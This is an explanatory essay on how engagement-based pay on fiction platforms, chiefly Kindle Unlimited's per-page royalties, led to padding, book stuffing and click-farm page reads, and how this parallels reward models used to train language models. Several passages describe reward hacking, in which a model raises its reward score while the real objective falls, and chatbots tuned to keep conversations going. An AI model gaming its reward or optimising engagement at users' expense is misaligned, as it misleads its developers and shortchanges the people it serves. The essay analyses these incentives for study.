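# What fiction markets that pay for engagement show about training language models on it

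## How authors' pay resembles a training reward

Much popular fiction now reaches readers through online platforms that pay authors for engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as pages read, chapters bought, time spent or return visits. Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription library, pays by the page. (Amazon renamed it Kindle Plus in October 2026 without changing its rules or price, according to McNeal (2026), in *Kindle Unlimited is dropping the Unlimited to go Plus*.) Chinese web-novel platforms sell stories by the chapter and share the takings with many of their authors. Other apps give fiction away and pay authors from advertising. Companies that run chatbots record similar behaviour, and some have used the records to choose or train language models, the programs that write a chatbot's replies. The fiction platforms started earlier. The Chinese industry dates from about 2002 and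 Amazon has paid by the page since July 2015, so there is a long record of what happened to writing when income depended on engagement.

A platform would presumably like to pay for books that readers are glad to have read. It can't measure that, so it pays for a proxy, which is a measurable quantity that earns payment or reward in place of the thing wanted. Amazon said it chose pages because authors had asked for pay that better matched the length of books and how much of them customers read, according to the announcement carried in BroadwayWorld's *Amazon Kindle announces the new policy*.

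Each month Amazon sets aside a shared fund and divides it among authors in proportion to pages read. *Amazon's new way of paying authors makes sense, and here's why* (Ingram, 2015) reproduces the company's example, in which the fund is $10 million and customers read 100 million pages in total. A 100-page book that 100 borrowers finish accounts for 10,000 pages and earns $1,000. A 200-page book that 100 borrowers read only halfway through, on average, also earns $1,000, because it accounts for the same number of pages.

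### Training a language model on a score

A language model is first trained to continue text. The RLHF Book, a textbook by Nathan Lambert, illustrates how little this resembles answering a question. Given the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with notes about an executive order, a gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave the name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

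One part of that further training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train the model on sample questions and answers so that it responds to questions with answers. Next they show people pairs of answers to the same question and record which answer each person prefers. They use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and outputs a score that predicts human approval. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

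In *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert compares two answers to the question of why the sky is blue. One explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than longer ones. The other mentions light, the atmosphere "and stuff". The annotator picks the first, and the reward model learns to score it higher. The usual design borrows a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, in which only the gap *d* between the two scores matters. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)), so a gap of zero means 50%, a gap of one about 73%, and a gap of two about 88%. Training fits the scores to the choices people made.

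A reward model can also change what a chatbot says without changing the language model. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N candidate replies, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Developers can train a reward model to predict almost any outcome they record, not just approval. Chai, which runs companion chatbots, has trained one to predict signs that a conversation would continue.

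Whatever the outcome, the score is a proxy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a compression of many qualities of an answer, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, into one number, so quite different answers can get the same score. Amazon's two $1,000 books are a small example. Problems start when a person or an algorithm tries hard to raise the number. Gaming means raising the proxy without raising the thing it stands for, and in trained models researchers also call it reward hacking. Some keep that term for the worse case, in which the real objective falls while the score rises. To guard against this, RLHF usually maximises the average score minus a penalty that grows as the model's answers drift away from those it gave before this stage of training.

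### What each payment unit counts

Fiction platforms have tried several proxies, and each one leaves out something different.

| Payment unit | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Text written: a fixed price per 1,000 characters or words | How much the author delivers | Whether anyone reads it |
| Book borrowed: a flat fee once a borrower passes a set point | That a reader opened the book and read a little | The book's length, and everything after the set point |
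| Page read: a rate for each page a reader reaches | How far readers get, in pages | Whether they enjoyed it, and whether a person was reading at all |
| Chapter bought: a share of what readers spend | Willingness to pay for the next instalment | What readers thought of the chapter once they had read it |
| Advertising earned by reading: a share of advertising income | Reading that brings in advertising money | Whether readers thought the time well spent |

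The categories overlap in practice. *Competition, Contracts, and Worker Efforts in Creative Production* (Wu and Zhu, 2018) studies a Chinese platform where readers buy chapters at one hundredth of a yuan per 1,000 characters, so chapter sales are partly a measure of length. The platform uses two contracts: a revenue-sharing contract that gives the author half of what readers spend on the book, and a pay-by-the-word contract that gives the author a fixed price for each unit of text, whatever readers do.

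Amazon counts pages in a standardised unit, the Kindle Edition Normalized Page (KENP). Under the rules in its *Royalties in Kindle+*, an author earns only the first time a subscriber reads or listens to a given page, so a novel that someone rereads every winter earns no more from that reader than one they finished once and forgot.

Time is probably the hardest of these quantities to interpret. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) discusses the problem for online video, where a creator can get people to watch for longer by improving the video's quality or by making it "moreish", so that they keep watching out of temptation. A platform that sells advertising by viewing time earns from both.

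### Three ways to earn more

The same accounting covers every unit in the table:

pay = rate × recorded units

recorded units = real reads + false reads

A false read is a page, chapter or visit that the system records although no one read it. Under pay-by-the-word contracts, authors are paid for the text they deliver, so reads, real or false, don't affect their income. Under every other payment scheme, an author can earn more by writing a better book that people read further into, by stretching the same value over more units, or by creating false reads. Stretching usually means padding, which is text that raises the paid length and gives the reader little.

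Suppose an author has a 400-page novel on a service that pays half a cent per page read. A thousand subscribers open it and read an average of 200 pages each, so the author earns $1,000 for 200,000 pages. The author wants to earn $1,200.

- A rewrite makes the story more gripping. The same thousand readers now get through 240 pages on average, and the total rises to 240,000 pages.
- Instead, the author pads the novel to 480 pages. Readers still give up halfway through the story, but halfway is now page 240. The total is again 240,000.
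- Or the author leaves the book alone and hires someone to run 100 accounts that flip through all 400 pages. That adds 40,000 false reads, and the total is 240,000 once more.

The royalty is $1,200 each time because the platform pays on the total. A platform with more detailed records could distinguish some of these cases, since the rewrite raises the share of the book that readers finish from 50% to 60%, while the padding leaves it at 50%.

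With a shared fund, the rate also depends on what other authors do. If the fund stays the same size and every author on the service pads by a fifth, total pages rise by a fifth, the rate drops from 0.5 cents to about 0.42, and the padded novel earns $1,000 again. An author who refused to pad would still have 200,000 pages and would earn about $833. Padding can therefore pay each author individually even when authors as a group gain nothing from it.

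Some readers want more of the story, so an increase in length isn't always padding. Wu and Zhu found that readers on the platform they studied praised authors who published more than the usual 3,000 characters a day and gave up on books that went several days without an update.

Gaming does not necessarily drive out quality. Immorlica and colleagues built a mathematical model in which creators compete for a platform's recommendation. Each creator chooses how much to invest in quality and how much in tricks that raise engagement but annoy the audience. Tricks take less effort than quality to produce the same engagement. Users refuse anything that leaves them worse off than not looking, so a creator who uses more tricks has to supply more quality to keep the audience. In the model's equilibrium, higher-quality items also carry more tricks, and the same correlation appears in a set of Twitter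 data. Making tricks require more effort can even lower the average quality of what people consume. However, "quality" in the model means the creator's useful effort, not the user's overall benefit, and users can end up worse off than if the platform had recommended items at random.

### Why effort moves to the measured part

How an author divides effort among better writing, padding and false reads depends on how much time or money each takes and how much it earns. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. They showed that strong pay for the measured parts draws effort away from the unmeasured ones. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, and the time a teacher spends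 on basic skills leaves less for the rest.

Suppose a worker divides time between two equally tiring tasks, and the employer can measure only the first. If the employer pays even a small bonus for the first task, the worker will spend all their time on it, because the second earns nothing extra. An employer who cannot do without the second task is therefore better off paying a flat wage, provided the worker will do a reasonable amount without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a homeowner who can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail.

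Much depends on whether the tasks really compete. In a more general version, for a worker who does not mind risk and does some of both tasks, the best rate of pay for the measured task is

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

where B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task is worth to the employer. C₁₂ is positive if effort on one task makes effort on the other more costly and negative if it makes it cheaper, and C₂₂, which is positive here, is the speed at which extra effort on the unmeasured task becomes more costly. When the tasks compete, the second term pulls the rate down, possibly to zero or below. When they help each other, it pushes the rate up.

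Paying authors by pages read could harm or help the quality of fiction. Writing a filler subplot takes time a novelist could spend on revision. But pages read depend partly on quality, unlike word count, because bored readers stop. When Amazon's system began, Ingram argued that it would encourage books that readers get through, and reported the view that it would discourage padding. Theory alone can't settle which effect is stronger, because that depends on how quickly padding drives readers away from actual books.

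Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory also covers false reads. They note that a worker may be able to manipulate the measure itself. If this wastes resources, they argue, the employer should weaken the incentive until the waste balances the real work it produces. Amazon has kept the incentive and added enforcement. It forbids authors to reward subscribers for reading with money, gift certificates or contest entries, and it monitors accounts for manipulation.

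### Changes in a market and changes in a model

Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument is mostly about one worker at a time. A fiction market has thousands of authors, and what it offers readers can change without any of them changing how they write. Suppose the average novel that readers see on a platform gets longer after a new pay rule. Existing authors may have started writing longer books, or authors who already wrote long books may have joined. The platform may also have moved long books to its front page without any change in the catalogue.

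Wu and Zhu studied a case in which entry, adaptation and promotion all changed at once, and they could measure each separately. In April 2014 the Chinese government began a campaign against internet pornography that closed dozens of romance-fiction sites. Authors from those sites, along with many newcomers, entered the platform under study, where the number of new romance novels nearly tripled while other genres grew only modestly. To isolate adaptation, Wu and Zhu followed books that were already under contract and compared romance with the other genres. They found that the romance authors nearly doubled the number of Chinese characters they published each month. The platform also promoted its contracted books nearly 20% more, and it favoured those under pay-by-the-word contracts because it keeps all the revenue from them.

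Oddly, the last change raised clicks and purchases most for the pay-by-the-word books, whose authors had not measurably changed how much they wrote or how original it was. Anyone looking only at sales would have credited the wrong authors with changing their work. An influx of competitors triggered the change, not a new pay rule, so the figures don't show what a change in pay would do. But the same mistake can arise in any study that compares a market before and after a pay change.

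Training a language model is more direct than sorting through a population of writers. The algorithm alters the parameters of one model, and the change carries into every conversation people then have with it. Best-of-N sampling is closer to promotion, since the language model produces the same candidates as before and the score only decides which of them a user sees. A company that tests several finished models on its users and keeps the one with the best retention (the share of users who come back after a set number of days) is doing something closer to replacing its authors.

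## How Kindle Unlimited's pay per page changed what authors wrote

In July 2015, about a year after Kindle Unlimited opened, Amazon switched from paying authors per borrow to paying them per page read. The evidence on what followed is rougher than Wu and Zhu's, consisting of Amazon's rules and monthly totals, a few authors' earnings, and what authors told reporters or wrote on their blogs. It is good evidence of what each rule rewarded but much weaker evidence of how many authors responded.

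### A flat fee past the first tenth

Amazon announced Kindle Unlimited on July 18, 2014, offering subscribers more than 600,000 books for $9.99 a month (*Introducing Kindle Unlimited*, 2014). An author earned a share of the fund the first time a subscriber read past 10% of a book. Amazon told authors in an e-mail, reproduced on the blog Madam Mayo (2014), that this was about the length of Kindle's free sample. Every borrow that passed the mark earned the same share, in effect a flat fee. The fee was $1.80 in the first month, according to Packer's *Kindle Unlimited borrow rate slumps by 15% to $1.54 for August*, and had fallen to about $1.35 by June 2015.

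Overland's *Welcome to the jungle* pointed out in 2015 that a 10-page story reached the 10 percent mark and earned its fee almost as soon as a subscriber opened it, while a 400-page novel earned nothing until someone had read 40 pages. *Bad romance*, Jeong's 2018 investigation for The Verge, quotes the novelist and blogger David Gaughran on the eight-page recipe and diet books that followed. Subscribers hated borrowing books that turned out to be so short.

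The rule also paid authors more for splitting long books into parts. At the June 2015 fee, a 600-page novel earned $1.35 from a subscriber who read it to the end. The same novel split into twelve 50-page parts could earn $16.20 from that subscriber.

### The switch to pages

Amazon announced pay per page on June 15, 2015 (Write on Sisters, *The New Kindle Unlimited Royalty Scale*), and applied it from July 1. The first month's rate was $0.005779 a page. Packer estimates that a normalised page held roughly 185 words at the time, so a 50-page story is about 9,000 words and a 600-page novel about 110,000. The table shows what an author earned from one subscriber under the last flat fee, the first page rate, and the June 2018 rate of $0.0046.

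| What the subscriber does | Flat fee, June 2015 | Per page, July 2015 | Per page, June 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads all of a 50-page short | $1.35 | $0.29 | $0.23 |
| Reads all of a 600-page novel | $1.35 | $3.47 | $2.76 |
| Gives up on the 600-page novel at page 100 | $1.35 | $0.58 | $0.46 |
| Reaches the end of a 3,000-page book | $1.35 | $17.34 | $13.80 |

The short lost nearly four-fifths of its income, while the novel's income more than doubled if subscribers finished it. The two rules paid the same at about 234 pages read, which is close to what the average borrower was already reading. Packer, in *228 KENPs is average read per borrow on Kindle Unlimited*, calculated that average by dividing the 1.9 billion pages that subscribers read in June 2015 by an estimated 8.3 million borrows. The average borrow therefore earned about as much after the switch as before it, but books whose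 borrowers read few pages earned less and books whose borrowers read many earned more. A 600-page novel earned more than before only if its average borrower read more than about 39% of it.

J.A. Konrath, an established thriller writer, earned $2,892 in July 2015 from page reads of one novel, *Whiskey Sour*, and said this was more than the flat fee would have brought because readers tended to finish the book. Stefania Mattana, a newer crime writer, told Overland that royalties had dropped on her shorter works and risen markedly on her longer ones. Amy Foster, who had written a guide to social security, said she had tried to make a dull subject entertaining and could now see from the page counts that it had worked. These are a few authors' own reports from the first months, but they fit the arithmetic of paying per page, and Foster described the response Amazon presumably wanted.

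Cutting a novel into parts also stopped earning authors more money. Written Word Media's *Amazon KDP & Kindle Unlimited* cites the novelist Hugh Howey's argument that 60,000 words now earned the same whether published as one novel or six short stories, which he considered fair to writers of both. Authors Guild's *Kindle Unlimited Royalty Pool Will Be Paid Per Page Starting July 1* warned that the change could slash the earnings of entire classes of authors. The Fussy Librarian's *Big changes on Kindle Unlimited royalties* called the change fair except to children's authors, since page count is a poor measure of an illustrated book's value.

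The rate soon fell. Cader (2015), in *Amazon KU Payment Drops 11 Percent For August*, reported that Amazon divided $11.8 million among 2.3 billion pages in the second month, or about $0.00514 a page. The most recent US rate in Written Word Media's *KDP Global Fund Payouts* is $0.004303, for June 2025, when the fund was $58.1 million. That implies roughly 13.5 billion pages, but the figure is inexact because rates differ between countries. On those figures, the number of pages read grew almost sixfold in ten years and the fund almost fivefold. For October 2026 the fund was $67.7 million, with another $3.4 million in bonuses, according to Amazon's notice in Releasebot's *Kindle Direct Publishing Updates & Release Notes* (2026). That total also covers the first days of audiobook listening, which Amazon added to the subscription on October 21.

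Jeong calls the shared fund a zero-sum game. This is true within any one month, once Amazon has set the amount, but less clearly true over several years. From 2016 to mid-2025, the US rate stayed between about 0.40 and 0.54 cents per page while the fund nearly quadrupled. Amazon reviews the fund every month to make enrolment attractive to authors. If it raises the fund when the number of pages read increases, it bears part of the cost of inflated books.

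### How book stuffing worked

Paying by the page shifted the incentive from pamphlets to huge books. Gaughran told Jeong that the first of these huge books ran to thousands of pages and were filled with machine translations of the same text into several languages, or with junk HTML code. Amazon removed those books and banned their authors. By 2018 some romance publishers were using a subtler method called book stuffing, which meant adding old, ghostwritten or junk books to the back of a title to raise its paid page count.

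Suppose a publisher has a new 300-page romance. At the June 2018 rate, the publisher earns $1.38 when a subscriber finishes it. The publisher then adds nine older novels of the same length after it, bringing the book to 3,000 pages. The cover and description still advertise the new romance, and a note at the front promises new material at the end, such as an unpublished novella. Some books also had a link that took readers straight to the end. The publisher now earns $13.80 from each subscriber credited with reaching the last page, which is more than the $9.99 the subscriber paid Amazon for the month.

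Bonus material can raise earnings even if most subscribers never reach the end. If nine in ten stop after the new story and one in ten reaches the end, the average borrow earns $2.62, nearly twice what the romance would earn alone. The additional material costs almost nothing because it already exists, and it can be reused. Indies Unlimited's *New Amazon Rules on eBook Bonus Content* (2018) describes publishers who put the same bonus books into one title after another. Amazon pays for the first time a subscriber reads a page in a given book, so the rules appear to let one subscriber generate royalties for the same novella in each title.

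The extra pages also brought in money in other ways. Amazon based its monthly All-Star bonuses on total pages read, and Indies Unlimited reports that prominent stuffers regularly won them. A publisher who expected $2.62 from a borrow could afford more advertising than one who expected $1.38. Jeong found that top romance authors could spend $50,000 on a single campaign and make a profit. A borrow counted like a sale in the bestseller rankings, so advertising that produced borrows also raised the book's rank, and more subscribers would see it.

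### Why stuffing resembled ordinary publishing

Bundling books is a respectable practice. Publishers have long sold omnibus editions, and mainstream authors put bonus stories and previews at the back of new novels. When Kindle Unlimited began paying per page, The Fussy Librarian suggested that novella writers who were losing money try combining several works into a collection of 200 pages or more. A subscriber who discovers an author through a ten-novel box set and reads all ten has actually read 3,000 pages, so the author has earned the payment for them.

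A file of ten novels is a fair bargain if it is labelled a "box set" and people read on because they like the author. The same file is a trick if it is sold as one new romance and people skip to the novella at the end. Even then, some readers may get a good deal if they stay for the older books and haven't read them before.

Observers also disagreed about what Amazon's rules already prohibited. Gaughran and Indies Unlimited both maintained that stuffing had always broken Amazon's terms and that the company had failed to enforce them. Jeong, writing about a wider set of practices that included newsletter swaps and coordinated marketing, judged that much of it was legal and technically within the terms. It is also unclear how much stuffing there was. Jeong saw titles of 2,000 and 3,000 pages in the romance charts, but only Amazon knows what share of the fund went to pages that nobody wanted.

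### Monthly releases, ghostwriters and themes in romance

Much of what romance authors complained about in 2018 had little to do with pay per page. Jeong reports a "30-day cliff", after which a book was likely to fall sharply in the charts and appear less often in Amazon's recommendations, so the top earners were trying to publish a new title every 30 days. Amazon doesn't disclose how its rankings work, but Jeong lists the cliff among the few things known for certain about them. An author paid only royalties on copies sold would face the same pressure to publish often.

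A monthly schedule is hard to keep up alone, and some publishers bought their books from ghostwriters. Besides interviews, Jeong had screenshots from Bookclicker, a private chat group for romance authors, in which members requested and sold ghostwritten work and discussed how stuffing worked. The screenshots show that the trade existed among these authors, but not how much of the genre was ghostwritten. Both incentives probably contributed to the trade, since a ghostwritten novel could be used as next month's release and later as filler at the back of another book.

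The claim that authors coordinated their themes rests on interviews alone. Dakota Willink, a romance author, told Jeong that her assistant had described members of the group all writing on the same theme each month: "daddy" books, "virgin" books, "boss" books, then Navy SEALs. Jeong also noticed a surge of titles about mountain men, but acknowledged that authors may just have been writing what readers wanted. If the scheme existed, its purpose was visibility in Amazon's search and charts, so it too would have been a response to ranking.

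Several authors also said that pursuing rankings was making romance more misogynistic. This, too, is opinion from interviews, without a comparison of the books before and after. Miscategorised books are easier to confirm because anyone could see them in the store. Jeong found one under "Multicultural & Interracial" romance that paired a blonde, blue-eyed woman with a werewolf of German descent. Publishers chose such categories because it was easier to top the chart with fewer competitors.

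One comparison does suggest that Kindle Unlimited encouraged stuffing. Zoe York, a bestselling romance author, said that all the stuffers published exclusively on Amazon and that the stores run by Apple, Kobo, Barnes & Noble and Google didn't have the problem. Stuffing would do little for authors paid by the copy. But another author, Margaret Bates, credited the human curators at Kobo and Barnes & Noble, who she said would catch stuffed books. Payment per copy, curation, or both could explain the absence of stuffing elsewhere.

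### Normalised pages and the 3,000-page cap

Amazon's first protection against inflated books was the normalised page. The count was supposed to use standard settings for font, line height and spacing, so that authors couldn't lengthen a book by changing its appearance, but this didn't work at first. *Even More Details about KENPC* (2015), by the book-formatting software company Vellum, reports a test in which a larger font raised the page count by 25%. Wider line spacing and gaps between paragraphs also raised it.

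A second version of KENPC, Amazon's page count, took effect on February 1, 2016. Amazon said that it standardised fonts and spacing better and that the average count would change by less than 5%. Packer reports in *The long and the short of the new Kindle Unlimited KENPC recount* that some novelists' page counts fell by 10% or more, while some non-fiction gained. BB eBooks estimated from its own tests that a page now held about 190 to 200 words, up from 170 to 180. Because authors split a shared fund, those whose page counts fell by more than the average received a smaller share. A third version followed in August 2017 (BookBeam, *Amazon Has Just Released KENPC v3.0*).

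The formatting trick had probably lost most of its value by 2018, when a spokesperson told Jeong that large fonts and wide spacing no longer affected the page count. Some authors were still using them, and Jeong couldn't establish whether they gained anything. But even a perfect page count would not have prevented stuffing, because an old novel added to the back of a new one still has just as many words.

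The February 2016 update also capped the pages Amazon would credit to an author at 3,000 per title per customer. Amazon said this would produce an "equitable distribution" of the fund, as quoted by Good e-Reader. Written Word Media thought the cap would mostly affect dictionaries and large reference works, along with some boxed sets. The cap limited what a single borrow could cost the fund, but it changed nothing below 3,000 pages. A publisher could still multiply the maximum royalty on a 300-page romance by ten by expanding it to 3,000 pages, the length some romances reached in 2018.

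Some authors then asked Amazon to lower the cap to 1,000 pages. At the June 2018 rate, this would have cut a stuffed book's maximum earnings per reader from $13.80 to $4.60. It would also have reduced earnings from legitimate box sets longer than 1,000 pages, and publishers could have evaded it by splitting the same material among three titles. Gaughran declined to join the campaign, arguing that Amazon needed to enforce its existing rules. Amazon's current royalty page doesn't mention a cap, so the 3,000-page limit may no longer apply.

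### The bonus rule and the removals of 2018

On June 1, 2018, Amazon changed its content guidelines to restrict stuffing. Bonus material could make up no more than about 10% of a book. Authors had to list it in the table of contents and label any book that combined several works as a collection. Amazon's *Bonus Content* still has much the same rule and requires the extra material to come at the end. For a 300-page romance, the limit allows about 33 bonus pages. At the June 2018 rate, a full read then earns $1.53, compared with $1.38 without the bonus, so an author who complies has little to gain from filler.

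Publishers of stuffed books found the exception within days. Gaughran reported that Tia Siren, a romance pen name, had added "A Romance Compilation" to existing titles, and that others were labelling some of their stuffed books "Collection" or "Compilation" but not all. Cassandra Dee's *Pregnant By My Boss: A Romance Compilation*, one of the top romances that June, ran to over a thousand pages. Readers could see more clearly what they were borrowing when a book was labelled, but publishers were still paid the same for the extra pages.

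Amazon also took the blunter step of removing authors' books. Chance Carter, the founder of Bookclicker and a bestselling romance author, had published many stuffed books. In May 2018 Carter offered readers a chance to win diamonds from Tiffany's if they reviewed the novel *Mr. Diamond*, which caused an outcry among other romance authors. On June 7 Amazon removed almost all of Carter's e-books. Indies Unlimited found that three of about thirty titles were left, all paperbacks from third-party sellers. By late June Amazon had also removed books by Cassandra Dee and several others.

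Observers treated the removals as a response to stuffing, but Amazon wouldn't say why it had acted or whether the new rule was involved. Carter was also accused of coordinating purchases to manipulate the charts, and the diamond giveaway alone could have been the reason. The case shows that Amazon was willing to remove a very successful author, but not that it did so because of the page counts.

Gaughran, in *Kindle Unlimited*, a post from later in 2018, estimates that perhaps half of Carter's circle had gone by the end of a second round of removals in July. The romance charts improved for a month or two, and a book seemed to need less promotion to reach the top 100. By September, reaching it was much harder again, because members who had escaped removal were back in the charts with several books each. Gaughran had campaigned for the removals and was judging the charts by eye, so this is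 one informed observer's impression. The page rate was about 0.45 cents in July and August, fell to 0.42 in September and rose to 0.52 by November, but it can't be used to check his account, because Amazon was adjusting the fund throughout and the rate often rises late in the year.

Amazon removed at least three more authors from the same circle that autumn. Gaughran also heard that people banned in the summer had returned under new pen names, or were preparing to, and were forming companies, hiring ghostwriters and commissioning covers. A ban does less damage to a publisher who works that way than to a novelist whose readers look for their name.

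## How Kindle Unlimited paid for pages nobody read

In the early years of pay per page, some publishers also collected money for pages that no one had read. They either got real subscribers to skip past the text or used fake accounts to turn the pages.

### Links from the front of a book to the back

A Kindle can detect which page is open, but not whether anyone is reading it. The security specialist Bruce Schneier explained in *Amazon Unlimited Fraud* (2016) that Kindle Unlimited recorded the furthest page a subscriber had reached when the device synchronised with Amazon, and paid the author accordingly. A subscriber who opened a book and skipped to page 400 therefore counted as having read 400 pages, according to News Sniffer's *Authors lose out again in Amazon pay-per-page scam*, an archived news report from April 2016.

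Suppose page 1 of a publisher's 3,000-page file has a link to the last page. At half a cent a page, a subscriber who taps the link earns the publisher $15, whatever the other pages contain, while one who reads three pages and gives up earns it one and a half cents.

*Amazon Takes Aim At Scammers But Hits Authors* (Gaughran, 2016) describes books with long runs of page breaks and messages urging readers to click through to the end. Books filled with machine translations put the English version last. According to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, some publishers offered readers a chance to win gift cards if they followed a link to the back of the book. Quartz quotes a romance in which a character's remarks about her mother's recovery from addiction run straight into a notice for a government helpline.

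Gaughran also reported that the man at the centre of the trade had posted a screenshot showing up to a million page reads a day, appeared to be selling a ready-made kit for $47, and ran a private Facebook group with more than 1,000 members. At half a cent a page, a million reads a day would bring in about $150,000 a month, or 1% of the $15 million fund at the time. But a screenshot is weak evidence, and someone selling a kit has reason to exaggerate.

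Amazon never described the flaw in those terms. Its 2015 announcement, as BroadwayWorld carried it, dealt with the length of a page, not with whether anyone had read it. A commenter on Schneier's post remembered 2015 press reports that Amazon would use the time spent on each page as a check. In March 2016 Gaughran asked Amazon when it would be able to count pages that subscribers had read and not skipped. Amazon replied that it couldn't give details but was working on a more robust way of counting, and that the amount of cheating was relatively small.

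That reply doesn't contradict the authors' account, and it would be odd if pages were already being counted correctly. The flaw may not have affected every device, though. GeekWire wrote in 2018 that jumping to the end had apparently counted as a full read "at one time and on some devices".

### Accounts that turned the pages

A link works only if a real subscriber taps it, but a click farm imitates customers with many accounts run by people or software. Gaughran (2017) explained in *Scammers Break The Kindle Store* that these businesses could borrow Kindle Unlimited books, page through them to generate royalties, or both. They advertised openly. One offered 100 borrows for $59, and 1,000 borrows with a guaranteed top-five place in any category for $209.

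A borrow raised a book's sales rank even if no one turned a page, so some click-farm customers were probably buying visibility rather than royalties. In July 2017 Gaughran watched a nine-month-old novel jump from about number 386,000 in the Kindle Store to number 1 within a day. The book had few reviews and no visible advertising, and its author had almost no following. Gaughran concluded that a click farm was responsible. The inference is reasonable, but only Amazon could see which accounts had borrowed the book.

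The page royalties could also pay for the accounts. In August 2017 the US rate was $0.00419 a page and a subscription cost $9.99 a month, so an account covered its fee after about 2,400 pages that month, or eight 300-page novels. Royalties on any further pages were profit, provided Amazon paid them. Someone who ran the accounts for other authors and kept 40% of the royalties would need nearly 6,000 pages per account, or about twenty novels a month, which software can easily page through but few people read.

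### What Amazon alleged and what arbitrators decided

On September 6, 2017, Amazon filed five demands for arbitration, its first cases over abuse of Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), its e-book self-publishing service. Amazon's terms send such disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. GeekWire obtained the demands, which covered several kinds of manipulation.

In its demand against Nilmer Rubio, a man from the Philippines, Amazon alleged that he approached authors and offered to inflate their page reads through hundreds of customer accounts in return for 40% of their profits. According to Quartz, Amazon also accused a UK-based operation of using bots or click farms to inflate page reads, and of placing five books on a bestseller list at once by reworking the same material.

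Other allegations concerned reviews and bestseller lists and had little to do with pages. Publishers Weekly reports that Amazon accused Hydra Enterprises, which was behind a series of books from The Learning Academy, of creating fake reviews. Amazon had removed 769 of the 956 reviews of Hydra's twelve books because it judged them abusive. It also accused Thomas Glenn, who ran a site called Free Book Service, of selling places on the bestseller lists.

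In July 2018 an arbitrator ordered Glenn to pay $75,000 in damages and $14,300 in fees, and Amazon asked a federal judge in Seattle to enforce the award, as GeekWire reported. Glenn had not answered Amazon's e-mails or taken part in the arbitration, so the arbitrator heard no defence. The damages were the most Amazon had sought in its original demand, but they were small compared with the more than $800,000 in sales that Amazon, citing PayPal's records, attributed to Glenn's website. The site was still online after the ruling and still advertised that it would "explode your book ranking".

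A federal court also confirmed an award against companies belonging to Jake Dryan, whom Amazon had named in another demand. Confirmation makes an award enforceable as a court judgment, but the court doesn't normally retry the facts.

People repeat the Rubio allegation more than any other about page reads, but it remains unproven. In June 2018 an Amazon spokesperson said the company was pleased with its settlements with "these parties", but Amazon did not respond when GeekWire later asked how the cases other than Glenn's had ended. A settlement doesn't establish that the accusation was true, and the Glenn award doesn't show that anyone faked page reads, because his case was mainly about rankings.

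### Who paid for the false reads

False reads lower the rate per page, just as padding does, so they can reduce other authors' income without costing Amazon anything. Suppose subscribers really read 3 billion pages in a month when the fund is $15 million, and click farms add 150 million false page reads. The rate drops from half a cent to about 0.476 cents per page, and an author with 200,000 pages read earns about $952 instead of $1,000.

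Schneier and News Sniffer's archived news report both concluded that the fraud didn't affect Amazon's costs, and the report argued that Amazon therefore had little motive to look hard for it. David Haywood Young, an author in the programme, disagreed in a comment on Schneier's post. He argued that because Amazon kept raising the fund and the rate per page stayed fairly constant, Amazon was paying for at least some of the cheating, and it wasn't clear that authors were losing money. In the example, Amazon would have to add $750,000 to the fund to hold the rate at half a cent.

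The steady rate is good evidence against the claim that cheats were draining authors' pay. But the rate might have been higher without the false reads, so authors may still have lost some money. The rate also varied somewhat. Quartz reported that July 2017's rate was the lowest up to then and August's the second lowest, although August's fund was the largest. Gaughran suspected that cheating had contributed to the fall, but an increase in honest reading would have had the same effect.

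Authors could also lose in ways that don't affect the page rate. According to Gaughran, Amazon gave some of its All-Star bonuses to cheats and later promised to take them back and give them to the authors who should have received them. A click-farmed book at the top of the charts displaces another book. Young thought this was the larger harm, and possibly the only one.

Amazon had a reason to act even when royalties gave it none, because its recommendations use sales ranks, and customers who find junk at number 1 in the charts will trust those recommendations less. Gaughran, who accused Amazon of ignoring detailed complaints for 18 months, therefore found its behaviour baffling as well as selfish. Amazon staff had assured him that the problem never reached the charts and was largely invisible to customers. But the novel he had watched reached number 1, and another suspicious title had done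 so about a week earlier.

### Caps, tracking and enforcement

The 3,000-page cap introduced in 2016 limited how much a book could earn when a reader jumped to the end. Vappingo's *Kindle Unlimited Page Reads*, a guide for authors updated in September 2026, still lists the cap. But it hardly affects click farms, because an account can page through ten 300-page novels instead of one very long file.

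Better tracking would address the cause, but it is hard to count pages correctly. Commenters on Schneier's post suggested crediting a page only after a subscriber had read several in a row, or checking each jump against that person's usual reading speed. They also noted that readers can have honest reasons to jump around a book, such as checking endnotes, using a technical manual's index, or following an adventure story that sends them to different pages.

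Kindle Unlimited paid for pages that people skipped, and it may also have failed to pay for some that they read. In October 2016 many authors complained that their page reads had fallen sharply the previous month. They suspected that Amazon wasn't counting pages read in Page Flip, a feature for looking through a book without losing one's place. Amazon said it saw no material amount of reading there. Packer, in *Amazon brings in KENPC v3.0 to iron out Kindle Unlimited page-flip blips*, links the complaint to the third version of the page count, which left most books' lengths unchanged.

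Tracking seems to have reduced the simplest abuse. Just Publishing Advice's *Yet Another Kindle Unlimited Scam* says that the problem with links to the last page appeared to be resolved, then discusses click farms. Amazon also banned such links. But tracking positions can't stop an account that turns every page in order at a believable speed. To catch it, Amazon has to look for suspicious patterns among accounts.

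Amazon now enforces its rules with machine learning, other automation and human reviewers, according to Written Word Media. It can also remove reads it considers false before it pays, because page totals may change until about the 15th of the following month, according to Amazon's *KENP Report*. If Amazon identifies false reads correctly, this is the best of the remedies, because it withholds the money without anyone having to prove who arranged the reads.

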